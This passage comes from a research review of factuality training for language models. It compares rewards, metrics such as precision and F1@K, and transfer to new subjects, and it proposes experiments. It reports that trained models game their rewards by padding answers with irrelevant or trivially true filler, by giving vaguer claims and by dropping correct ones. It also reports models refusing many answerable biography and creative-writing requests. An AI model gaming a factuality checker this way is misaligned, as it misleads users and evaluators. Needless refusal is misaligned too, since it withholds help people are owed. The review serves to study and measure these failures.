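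This rule favors omission. Suppose an answer makes n claims, and claim i passes the check with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

With 20 claims that each have a 95 percent chance of passing, the expected reward is 0.36. Cutting the answer to ten claims raises it to 0.60, and a refusal receives a reward of 1. Adding another claim never raises the expected reward, however likely the claim is to be true. Correcting a mistake brings no more reward than deleting it, and deleting is easier because the model does not need to know the right answer.

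A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the trained model from refusing everything. In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when the strength of this penalty was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. This experiment was presumably on their 4-billion-parameter model, since they used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter one. The right strength therefore seems to vary from model to model.

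After training, the average biography from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect ones fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed nearly five correct ones, so the model was much better than chance at choosing what to leave out. The mean error rate fell from 76.2 to 45.8 percent.

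The shorter answers also did almost as well on AlpacaEval's general instructions, where the length-adjusted win rate fell from 54.7 to 53.9 percent. Online training with VeriScore's precision as the reward lowered it to 42.2 percent. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that this model had learned to write irrelevant truths and high-level statements that were trivially true. Their version of the VeriScore reward seems to have lacked the relevance term used for FactGRPO's main model. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10 percent, which would have helped protect the Binary RAR model's score.

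An independent test in *Only Say What You Know*, which used Binary RAR as a baseline for a rival method, did not find the same pattern. It measured F1@K, which should rise noticeably if a model keeps its correct claims and drops most of its wrong ones. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48.2 to 55.7, so the effect may depend on the model.

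Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also gave credit only to answers in which every claim had support, and subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information. In one version, the checker assessed only the final answer, and in the other it also assessed a summary of the model's reasoning. The next table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on 100 prompts from each test set, with average claims per answer calculated from their precision figures and total counts.

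| Test set | What the checker saw | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Answer only | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Biographies | Answer and summary | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | Answer only | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| LongFact | Answer and summary | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the second version removed errors and added correct claims. On LongFact, where the original model was already right 90 percent of the time, the answer-only version removed nearly ten true claims to eliminate two false ones, which is hardly better than deleting claims at random. Reported precision rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent even though the answers lost more true claims than false ones. When errors are rare and the model cannot identify them, an all-or-nothing reward pushes it to delete many correct claims.

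Wang and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and detail. They checked the biographies by hand and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30 percent of the requests.

### How much comes from brevity alone

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, included a control that the studies of preference training lack. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their work is only an analogy for preference training. They had a model write ten answers about each subject, split the answers into claims, removed some and merged the rest into a new paragraph. If no claims remained, they used a refusal instead. They then trained the model to imitate these paragraphs and refusals.

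The study compared three ways of choosing which claims to keep. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. The control kept claims at random. All three kept the same number of claims from each training answer. The results are for Mistral-7B on biographies of 932 people who were not in the training data.

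| Claims kept for training | Precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe raised precision by 47 points, compared with 24 for random selection, so about half of the gain did not require choosing true claims over false ones. The random and probe-trained models wrote answers of similar length and refused about equally often, so the rest of the gain came from choosing true claims.

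Newman and colleagues tested three models on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. Across the nine combinations, the random control produced between a fifth and two-thirds of the probe's gain. The share was most often about a quarter, but it was near the high end for Mistral's biographies.

The control also measures more than the effect of brevity, because the factual filters determined how many claims to keep. That number was the smallest number of supported claims that any filter found. A random training answer about an obscure person would therefore be short, or a refusal, because the filters accepted little of what the model had said about that person. So the random model could still learn when to say little, though not which claims to prefer. A control that cut every answer to the same length would probably have gained less.

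Mistral lost more than half of its correct claims in training, whereas Binary RAR kept its correct claims. Multiplying the average precision by the average number of claims gives about 19 supported claims per biography before training and 8 afterwards, not counting refusals. Unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2 or 3.

Some of the remaining claims contained very little information. Newman and colleagues had two people rate 100 of the probe-trained model's biographies for detail, ignoring accuracy. A score of 0 meant a refusal or only trivial information, 1 meant a vague or awkward answer, and 2 meant a solid, detailed one. The average was 0.95, or 1.15 without the 17 refusals. Both raters gave the top score to only 37 of the 100, while the original model's biographies were always quite detailed. A claim checker would have no reason to reject one answer that scored 0, "Gregor Wentzel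 was born and is known for his work."

The probe seems to favor general claims over specific ones. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it accepted the claims that he died and that he published books, while only the Wikipedia filter accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. For every model and subject, the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter on average than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted. A general statement is more likely to be true than a specific one, so a filter based on confidence tends to keep general statements.

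### Padding and the choice of K

A model can lower its error rate by adding true statements that nobody asked for, rather than by leaving things out. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims and found them in about two-fifths of the biographies (178 to 223 of 490) from each model that answered at length.

Their best example comes from a FactGRPO model trained without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and that garden designers plan gardens, consider the soil and climate, and aim for a desired look. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. The sculptor's biography, which is mostly correct and entirely on topic, would score 0.67. Restoring the relevance term would not change which answer scores higher, because it adds at most 0.1.

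To measure the effect on the scores, Amatya and colleagues had another model identify irrelevant claims and gave no credit for them.

| Model | Biographies: precision | After filtering | Alpaca-Fact: precision | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

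Filtering lowered every score by 4 to 15 points, a larger change than any of the three methods produced. These drops are upper limits, because the human raters agreed with only 55 percent of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

The untrained model also padded its answers, though. Its biographies contained 1.4 filler claims on average, compared with 1.1 in FactGRPO's. FactGRPO had slightly more filler only on Alpaca-Fact, at 4.4 claims compared with 4.0. Its reward clearly favors padding, but 400 steps of training hardly increased the amount. A longer run might increase it, as happened when the FactGRPO team rewarded precision and detail without relevance.

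F1@K discourages omission by counting recall, but it creates its own incentive to pad. Suppose a model is considering one more claim, which has a probability p of being supported. Adding the claim raises precision on average if p is greater than the current precision, S/T. As long as the supported count is below K, adding it raises F1@K if

$$p>\frac{S}{T+K}$$

which is half the current F1@K. Each measure thus sets a different standard for how sure the model should be before it says something. These are the standards for the sculptor's biography, with 14 of 20 claims supported.

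| Measure | Another claim raises the score if its chance of being supported is above |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | No claim can raise it |
| Precision | 70% |
| F1@20 | 35% |
| F1@64 | 17% |
| F1@178 | 7% |

At K = 178, a model can raise its expected score by adding a claim that has only a 10% chance of being correct. K acts as a target length because recall stops rising once the answer contains K supported claims, and the probability of being correct that another claim needs to raise the expected score then jumps to the answer's current precision.

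The choice of K also changes the reported scores. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for the same biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models. The untrained model scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The lower K came from a group that included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median number of claims. The models ranked in the same order at each K, so K matters less for ranking these models than for comparing scores between papers.

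### Rewards for what the model knows

Defenders of factuality training can argue that omission and padding come from particular rewards, and that a better reward would avoid both. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, called KLCF, that gives the model credit for stating facts the base model could already produce. Before training, the researchers sample eight answers to each question from the base model and check the claims against Wikipedia. They turn the supported claims into a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant details.

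During online training, the reward has three main parts: the share of the checklist that the answer covers, the share of checklist items it gets right among those it states or contradicts, and a truthfulness score from a small model that estimates whether each claim in the answer is true. Padding the answer with facts about soil and climate would not help with the checklist, but it could raise the average truthfulness score.

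Li and colleagues varied the weights on these parts, which shows the effect of each one directly. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained from the base model. LongWiki is a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, with recall measured at K = 32. The win rate is the share of LongFact answers that a judging model preferred to the base model's.

| Reward | Biography precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
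|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half and the judge usually preferred the untrained model. Adding the checklist to the reward lowered precision somewhat but restored all of the lost recall. The combined reward raised LongWiki precision by nearly 12 points over the untrained model with no loss of recall, which is hard to explain by shorter answers alone.

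An even more useful comparison starts from a version of the same model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Online training with FActScore as the reward brought its LongFact precision to 78.0 percent and recall to 40.6 percent. KLCF reached almost the same precision, 78.3 percent, but its recall was 66.8 percent, so its answers contained about 60 percent more supported claims.

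However, KLCF does not necessarily reduce the number of errors. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot, LongFact precision rose from 78.8 to 80.8 percent and recall at K = 64 rose from 41.2 to 68.6 percent. These figures imply roughly 26 supported and 7 unsupported claims per answer before KLCF training, and 44 supported and 10 unsupported claims afterwards. FactAlign similarly added much more correct information and a few more mistakes to Gemma-2B's answers.

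Calibration is another way to keep useful content. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues trained reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. They used supervised fine-tuning, then trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one. Average F1 across five test sets rose from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the Qwen models' final answers became 56 to 63 percent shorter.

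Recall counts supported claims only up to K, so if the original answers had more than K, the trained model could drop the surplus without any effect on F1. Otherwise, losing half of the correct claims would normally lower the score, so much of the deleted text must have been wrong, repetitive or free of checkable claims.

Luo, Peng and colleagues also changed the labels by hand. Answers became longer when they marked unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse, so the labels control how much the model says. How well this works depends on the labels' accuracy. On biographies and FAVA, the labels matched the facts better than the untrained model's own judgments did.

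### When an answer should say less

A shorter answer is not necessarily a worse one. Suppose a true claim is worth b to the reader and a false one does harm c. Including a claim with probability p of being true helps on average if

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If an error does as much harm as a true claim does good, the model should include any claim that is more likely true than false. If an error does nine times as much harm as a true claim does good, the model should include a claim only when it is at least 90 percent sure. Someone collecting ideas for a novel might accept the lower standard, while a patient checking a drug's side effects would want the higher one.

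We can use the same reasoning to weigh omitted true claims against removed errors. Binary RAR's biographies lost about one true claim for every 80 errors removed, which almost any reader would accept. The probe-trained Mistral model lost about one for every four errors removed. On LongFact, the answer-only version of the method by Wang and colleagues lost five true claims for each error removed. That would be worthwhile only if one error did at least as much harm as five true claims do good, which seems unlikely for most LongFact questions, since they ask for as much detail as possible.

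In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose a target precision, because no single target suits everyone. They took biographies written by Mistral-7B, removed the claims in which the model had the least confidence until the rest met a given target, and trained the model to write such answers when given that target. The next table shows the share of test biographies that met each target.

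| Mistral-7B | 80% precision | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model to include only claims it was confident about did not help. Training helped, but at every target level more than three-quarters of the answers still missed the target. A user who asked for 90 percent precision would get it about one time in eight, so the setting works more like a request for caution and does not guarantee the requested precision.

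It also matters which facts an answer omits. A biography of Marie Curie that omits her Nobel Prizes is worse than one that omits the street where she lived, but precision and F1@K treat the two omissions alike. *Beyond Precision* proposes measuring recall against a list of reference facts, with more weight on the important ones. It finds that longer answers often have higher recall and lower precision, and that length helps little when the difficulty is choosing the right facts.

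### Precision at equal numbers of relevant claims

A study would need to compare models at the same number of relevant claims to tell whether training makes answers more accurate or only shorter. Each model would answer the same prompts at several lengths, and the researchers would discard duplicate and irrelevant claims before plotting precision against the number left. If training only makes a model say less, its results will fall on the untrained model's curve, toward the end with fewer claims. If it makes the model more accurate, the model's curve will be higher.

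The most important control would be the untrained model's answers with the least confident claims removed until both models' answers contain the same number of claims. Preference training would need to produce more accurate answers than this filter to show that it does more than omit claims. The comparison would also have to cover the same people for both models, because a model that refuses to write about obscure people is left with easier subjects. Human raters would need to score how specific the claims are, since a model could otherwise appear more accurate by being vaguer.

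Gong and colleagues came close to this design by plotting precision against the total number of claims. Their trained model was generally more accurate than the untrained one at equal length, most clearly at high precision, but they say its advantage over prompting alone was not large. They did not remove irrelevant claims, and they tested one small model on biographies.

The best evidence on this question from preference training is Amatya and colleagues' retest of FactAlign's released model. The original Llama-3-8B made 46.0 claims per answer and the trained model made 45.2. The SAFE-style scorer excludes claims it classifies as irrelevant. The trained model made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones at almost the same length, so shortening cannot explain the gain. Vaguer claims could still explain part of it, but nobody has checked.

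## Whether gains carry over to subjects absent from training

A test can differ from the training data in several ways. It may cover new subjects within the same area, such as people whose biographies the model never wrote in training. It may cover a new area, such as diseases instead of people. Or it may use a new kind of prompt, such as an open question instead of a request for a biography. A general assistant has to handle all three, because no training set covers everything users ask about. Tian and colleagues tested FactTune only on new people and new medical conditions, with the same kinds of prompt as in training.

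New prompts are often harder to begin with, so transfer should be measured by the gain over the untrained model on the same prompts. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, for example, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit posts and their summaries, using SFT followed by KTO. They did not measure factuality, but had a judging model compare the model's summaries with human-written ones. Training raised the share of comparisons the model won from 45 to 81 percent for Reddit posts, and from 16 to 51 percent for news articles. The gains were nearly equal, at 36 and 35 points, although the final rate was much lower for news.

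### From biographies to open-ended prompts

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether gains carry over to a new kind of prompt. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies of famous people, then gave them 100 prompts from FAVA, such as a request to explain the company Hypermarcas. They used DPO and four alternatives: KTO; IPO, which aims to avoid over-fitting the pairs; CPO, which doesn't use the frozen copy of the model; and RSO, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough. The table gives the average number of claims per FAVA answer.

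| Training | Llama-2: supported | Unsupported | Precision | Llama-3: supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 12.0 | 60.4% | 27.0 | 12.0 | 69.1% |
| DPO | 19.1 | 11.5 | 62.4% | 29.2 | 10.8 | 72.3% |
| IPO | 19.6 | 11.3 | 64.3% | 26.8 | 11.9 | 68.1% |
| KTO | 18.6 | 12.1 | 61.3% | 27.2 | 12.1 | 69.2% |
| CPO | 19.6 | 12.0 | 62.3% | 28.0 | 11.0 | 71.4% |
| RSO | 19.2 | 11.7 | 62.2% | 28.5 | 11.5 | 70.9% |

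Precision rose in nine of the ten runs, but usually only slightly. DPO cut the error rate by 5 percent for Llama-2 and 10 percent for Llama-3. The gain across all ten runs averaged 3.2 points on new biographies and 1.7 on FAVA, so about half of it carried over to FAVA.

If the difference between two models' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is again a guess, the margin of error with 100 prompts is about four points. No gain in the table clearly exceeds that. The runs also share their prompts and starting models, so nine rises out of ten are weaker evidence than they would be if the runs were independent.

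The claim counts are more encouraging. After DPO, Llama-3's answers contained 2.2 more supported claims and 1.2 fewer unsupported ones on average, so the gain in precision did not come from making fewer claims.

### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the weak transfer. One is under-alignment, in which training barely changed how the model answers unfamiliar prompts. The other is over-alignment, in which the model learned incidental features of the training biographies and might answer a question about Einstein's contributions with vague praise.

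To decide between them, they compared the model before and after training one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The trained model wrote an answer, and at each position i the untrained model received the same prompt and the same preceding tokens. The researchers then compared how highly each model ranked the token tᵢ that the trained model had written:

$$\delta_i=\text{rank}_{\text{before}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})-\text{rank}_{\text{after}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

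A token counts as shifted if δ is above zero. Suppose the trained model writes that the fictional sculptor was born in "Ghent", its first choice, while the untrained model ranks "Ghent" second, after "Bruges". Then δ is 1, so the token has shifted.

In Llama-2's answers, tokens shifted by the training were about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main problem was under-alignment, meaning that training had changed the model's answers too little.

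The count of shifted tokens shows that training changed less on FAVA, but it doesn't show that more change would have helped. Biographies have a standard form, and many of the shifts there may be stylistic, with no counterpart in an article about a company. The count also gives a changed conjunction the same weight as a changed birth year. Because the untrained model is always given the trained model's earlier words, one shifted token can redirect a whole paragraph in which no other token counts as shifted.

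Some of the paper's other results don't fit well with its conclusion that the model had simply learned too little. If that were the problem, more training pairs should have helped, but Llama-2's precision on FAVA soon peaked as the number of pairs grew. The token analysis also left out short questions, where some scores fell more than one would expect if the model had barely changed.

The researchers suspected that a score for a whole biography is too coarse to teach a model which facts are wrong. As a remedy, they added 2,063 single-fact preferences for each model. ChatGPT split the training biographies into facts, and each model judged every fact true or false several times. The researchers kept the facts on which a model's judgments varied and, for each one, paired a right judgment with a wrong one. As a control, they built similar pairs from trivia questions about the same people. The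 next table shows FAVA precision averaged over the five training methods.

| Training data | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 69.1% |
| Biography pairs | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| Biography pairs and trivia questions | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Biography pairs and single-fact preferences | 64.9% | 67.7% |

Training on single-fact preferences raised Llama-2's precision and lowered Llama-3's with all five methods. With DPO, Llama-3's precision fell from 72.3 to 69.5 percent, and its answers lost nearly four supported claims each while the number of unsupported claims hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues report an overall improvement for Llama-3, but it comes almost entirely from short questions. Llama-2, the only model in the token analysis, may therefore be under-aligned, but the single-fact training proposed as a remedy made Llama-3's long answers worse.

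### From general questions to biographies

Gu and colleagues did the reverse, training on broad data and testing on biographies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Mask-DPO on 8,046 ANAH questions about 2,682 topics, such as "What is a hei-tiki?" (a Māori pendant). The topics are usually named things and may include people, so biographies are more clearly a new kind of prompt than a new subject area. The table shows FActScore results on 183 biographies.

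| Model | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5% |

Mask-DPO raised precision by nine points, but the average biography lost 4.7 supported claims along with 16.3 unsupported ones. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have left 9.5 supported claims instead of 12.2, so the model dropped unsupported claims more often than chance would predict. FactTune, trained on the same questions, gained almost as much precision and lost less than one supported claim, so a reader might well prefer its biographies. Gu and colleagues point out that the Mask-DPO model nearly matches the precision of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the larger model's biographies contain almost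 twice as many supported claims.

Both methods improved FActScore more on biographies than on new ANAH questions, which are the kind used in training. Mask-DPO gained 9.1 points on biographies and 6.1 on ANAH, and FactTune gained 7.7 and 3.2. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the model had mainly learned about the training topics and closely related ones. A general tendency to drop doubtful claims fits better, since before this training, the model made 48 claims per biography and only 27 per ANAH answer, so it had more to drop in biographies.

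Other tests of the same kind of transfer gave conflicting results. Huang and Chen's FactAlign models gained three to eight points on biographies after training on LongFact questions. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model as Gu and colleagues on general or short questions, using five other methods, but none significantly raised precision on biographies in the main test. The source of evidence used to check answers may partly explain the conflict. FActScore normally relies on Wikipedia, and the ranking of the models in the October 2026 study changed when the checker used Wikipedia instead of the web.

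### More topics and nearer topics

Gu and colleagues also tested whether variety in topics or in questions per topic helps more. They reduced one or the other in the training data and measured the share of correct sentences in answers about new ANAH topics.

| Share of data | Fewer topics, three questions on each | All topics, fewer questions on each |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Two-thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
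| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same amount of data, covering more topics worked better. The advantage was four points with a third of the data but only 1.5 points with two-thirds. With two-thirds, the model trained on all topics also wrote fewer correct sentences (444 compared with 518). Gu and colleagues also report that the score rose faster when they added topics than when they added questions, but this isn't further evidence, because both series end at the same full dataset and the one that starts lower has to rise faster. The advantage of covering more topics may still explain why adding biographies of famous people soon stopped helping in experiments by Yuan and colleagues, since the biographies added examples without adding variety.

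To explain why training on some topics helps with others, Gu and colleagues suggest that a language model's knowledge forms a kind of graph. Each topic v has a position φ(v), and related topics lie close together. A hallucination is a slip from one topic to a neighbor, as when a biography of the sculptor includes an event from another Belgian sculptor's life. They propose that slips become rarer as the distance D between two topics grows:

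$$P(v\to u)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{D\big(\phi(u),\phi(v)\big)}$$

If training stops slips from topic v to topic u by moving the two topics apart, it should also reduce slips from u to v, because the distance is the same in both directions. This should hold even if u never appears in the training data.

One prediction is that training on topics close to the test topics helps more than training on distant ones. To test this, Gu and colleagues represented each topic by the model's internal activity, assigned each training topic to its nearest test topic, and split each resulting group into a near half and a far half. They trained one model on all the near halves and another on all the far halves. They repeated the experiment with distances measured with other models and with random halves.

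| Source of the distances | Llama-3.1: far | Near | InternLM2: far | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 68.9% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| The other model in the table | 69.0% | 69.2% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| An OpenAI embedding model | 71.3% | 72.2% | 65.6% | 66.8% |
| None (two random halves) | 70.6% | 71.1% | 64.8% | 65.6% |

Training on the near half of the topics had its largest advantage over training on the far half when the distances came from the model itself. This suggests that the connections between topics differ from model to model, as hypothesized. But the Llama model trained on near topics also wrote 18 percent fewer sentences than the one trained on far topics, with 68 fewer correct and 83 fewer wrong. InternLM2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Training on near topics may have shortened the models' answers rather than improved their knowledge. Llama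 models trained on two random halves wrote answers that differed in length by about as much, so the near-far difference in length may also be chance.

The hypothesis also predicts that training changes the model's knowledge, not just which answer it gives first. To test this, Gu and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to each question and kept the best one. If training had only taught the model to put its best answers first, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. With one attempt, the untrained model scored 47.8 percent and the trained model 70.7 percent; with 256, they scored 81.0 and 94.1 percent. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 13 but did not close, and Gu and colleagues concluded that training had changed the model's knowledge.

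Their measure cannot support that conclusion. It defines the "best" answer as the one with the highest share of correct sentences, so three safe, correct sentences score higher than ten detailed ones with a single mistake. A model that has learned to leave out doubtful claims will therefore stay ahead no matter how many answers are sampled, even if training added no knowledge. They contrast their result with earlier work on mathematics, where the gap closed, but a mathematical problem has one right answer, and a model gets no credit for leaving it out.

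### Between biographies, plots and medical terms

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues trained models on one of three subject areas and tested them on the other two. As in their other experiments, they used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. The table gives results for answers filtered by their probe, a classifier of the model's internal activity. Claims are averaged over the answers that were not refusals.

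| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral: precision | Claims | Refusals | Llama-2: precision | Claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nothing | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0.0% |
| Biographies | Plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% | 55.2% | 10.9 | 44.6% |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% | 49.2% | 9.5 | 32.4% |
| Plots | Nothing | 13.6% | 10.0 | 0.0% | 47.4% | 21.1 | 0.0% |
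| Plots | Biographies | 59.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% | 53.2% | 12.8 | 0.5% |
| Plots | Medical terms | 54.1% | 10.3 | 0.7% | 46.4% | 9.1 | 14.7% |
| Medical terms | Nothing | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0.0% | 33.2% | 68.3 | 0.0% |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0.0% | 49.2% | 28.2 | 0.0% |
| Medical terms | Plots | 52.0% | 18.8 | 0.7% | 45.2% | 22.9 | 0.4% |

Precision rose in eleven of the twelve cases, typically by about half as much as after training on the tested area itself. But the answers became much shorter in nearly every case. Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that Mistral's medical answers went from about 23 supported claims to 13 after training on biographies. The random-filter control showed within each area that brevity alone raises precision. Newman and colleagues did not run that control across areas, and they caution that they did not match the length of the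 training answers between areas.

Mistral's answers about plots are the exception. After training on biographies, they contained as many claims as before, but their precision more than quadrupled. Their precision before training was 13.6 percent, which is suspiciously low next to Llama-2's 47.4, so the training may have fixed a problem with how Mistral handled the prompt.

Training on one subject shortened answers on nearly all the others, but how often models refused depended on both the training subject and the test subject. Models trained on plots refused almost half of the requests for biographies, while models trained on biographies refused hardly any requests about plots or medical terms.

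### Better recall or more caution

Training could improve answers on new subjects by making the model better at recalling facts it already stores. It could also teach the model to leave out low-confidence claims on any subject. Both raise precision, but only better recall gives the reader more correct information.

Frontier models have room for better recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that they directly recalled only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the facts in its test, although they had encoded nearly all of them. Failed recall accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors.

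Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, showed that training can improve recall of facts the training never covered. They used online reinforcement learning on short questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including no answer. They removed every test question about a fact in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Training on one question set also helped on others, except where SimpleQA was involved.

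The untrained models could usually produce the same facts when given 256 attempts per question. Training made existing knowledge easier to retrieve but added little or no new knowledge.

In the same experiments, DPO raised accuracy by only about one point, averaged over three models and three question sets, compared with ten for online training. FactTune and Mask-DPO both rely on DPO, so better recall is a less likely explanation for their gains on new subjects. Online training on long answers might improve recall more, but a precision reward also encourages omissions, which the reward used by Yang and colleagues did not.

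In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that learned caution can transfer to new subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 general instructions after removing from the example answers any claims the model did not seem to know. One version, UNIT, removed claims to which the model assigned a low probability. Another, Recall Rewrite, asked the model five questions about each claim, removed claims it could not recall consistently, and replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained. They tested the models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 varied topics, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table gives total claims and unsupported claims, with the latter calculated from the published percentages.

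| Training answers | Biographies: supported | Unsupported | Refusals | WildHalu: supported | Unsupported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 2 |
| UNIT | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 55 |

UNIT removed nearly a third of the errors in biographies and kept almost all the correct claims, although its training data consisted of general instructions. Recall Rewrite removed far more errors, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite removed about 1,900 correct claims and only 1,300 wrong ones. Becker and colleagues describe the result as "a more conservative response policy" rather than as better factual writing.

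Another experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals at 302. The model refused to write 214 biographies when trained with only known claims, but just four when trained with only unknown ones. It had therefore learned from the examples when to refuse, not just how often, and applied this to people absent from training. The Recall Rewrite model also refused where it made no sense to do so. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

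*Only Say What You Know* teaches a model caution by having it label the reliability of its own reasoning. The training prompts came from ELI5, a collection of questions asking for simple explanations. After the first training stage, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose by almost ten points on biographies and by one to two and a half points on four other sets. F1 also counts recall, so on prompts unlike those in training, the model must have been fairly good at telling which claims to leave out.

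Results for outright refusal are less consistent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and reports better refusals in most of eight subject areas, including some outside the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that refusals learned through instruction tuning transfer poorly between areas and that further fine-tuning can weaken them.

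These results suggest that caution is the main thing that transfers. Answers on new subjects contained fewer supported claims in the experiments by Gu and colleagues and in most of those by Newman and colleagues. The best evidence for better recall in long answers comes from Llama-3, whose FAVA answers contained more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones after DPO. But that was a single run on 100 prompts, and nobody checked whether the extra claims were specific.

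### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could separate recall from caution by testing facts that the model is not allowed to leave out. They would train the model only on biographies, then test it on new areas such as rivers, court cases and diseases. For each of 300 test subjects, they would list ten specific facts in advance and check that none appear in the training data. They would also ask the model about each fact 256 times before training, to learn which facts it can produce at all.

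Each model would then write about every subject twice, once freely and once as a profile with ten headings that each need a definite entry. The researchers would mark each listed fact as right, wrong or missing in the free answer, counting vague statements as missing. The two explanations predict different results.

| Measure in the new areas | If recall improves | If caution increases |
|---|---|---|
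| Facts that the untrained model stated wrongly | Many become right | Most go missing |
| Facts that the untrained model stated correctly | Nearly all remain | Some go missing |
| Accuracy of the compulsory profile | Rises, mainly for facts the untrained model sometimes produced | Stays the same |

Two comparison models would show whether these measures work. One would be trained by online reinforcement learning on short questions, as Yang and colleagues did, and should improve the compulsory profile. The other would be trained to imitate biographies with the lowest-confidence claims removed, and should change only the free answers.

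If one fact in ten changes between right and wrong, 3,000 facts would give a margin of error of about one point on the profile, or somewhat more because facts about the same subject are related. Ordering the new areas by their distance from biographies would also test the graph hypothesis, which predicts that gains on the profile shrink as the distance grows.

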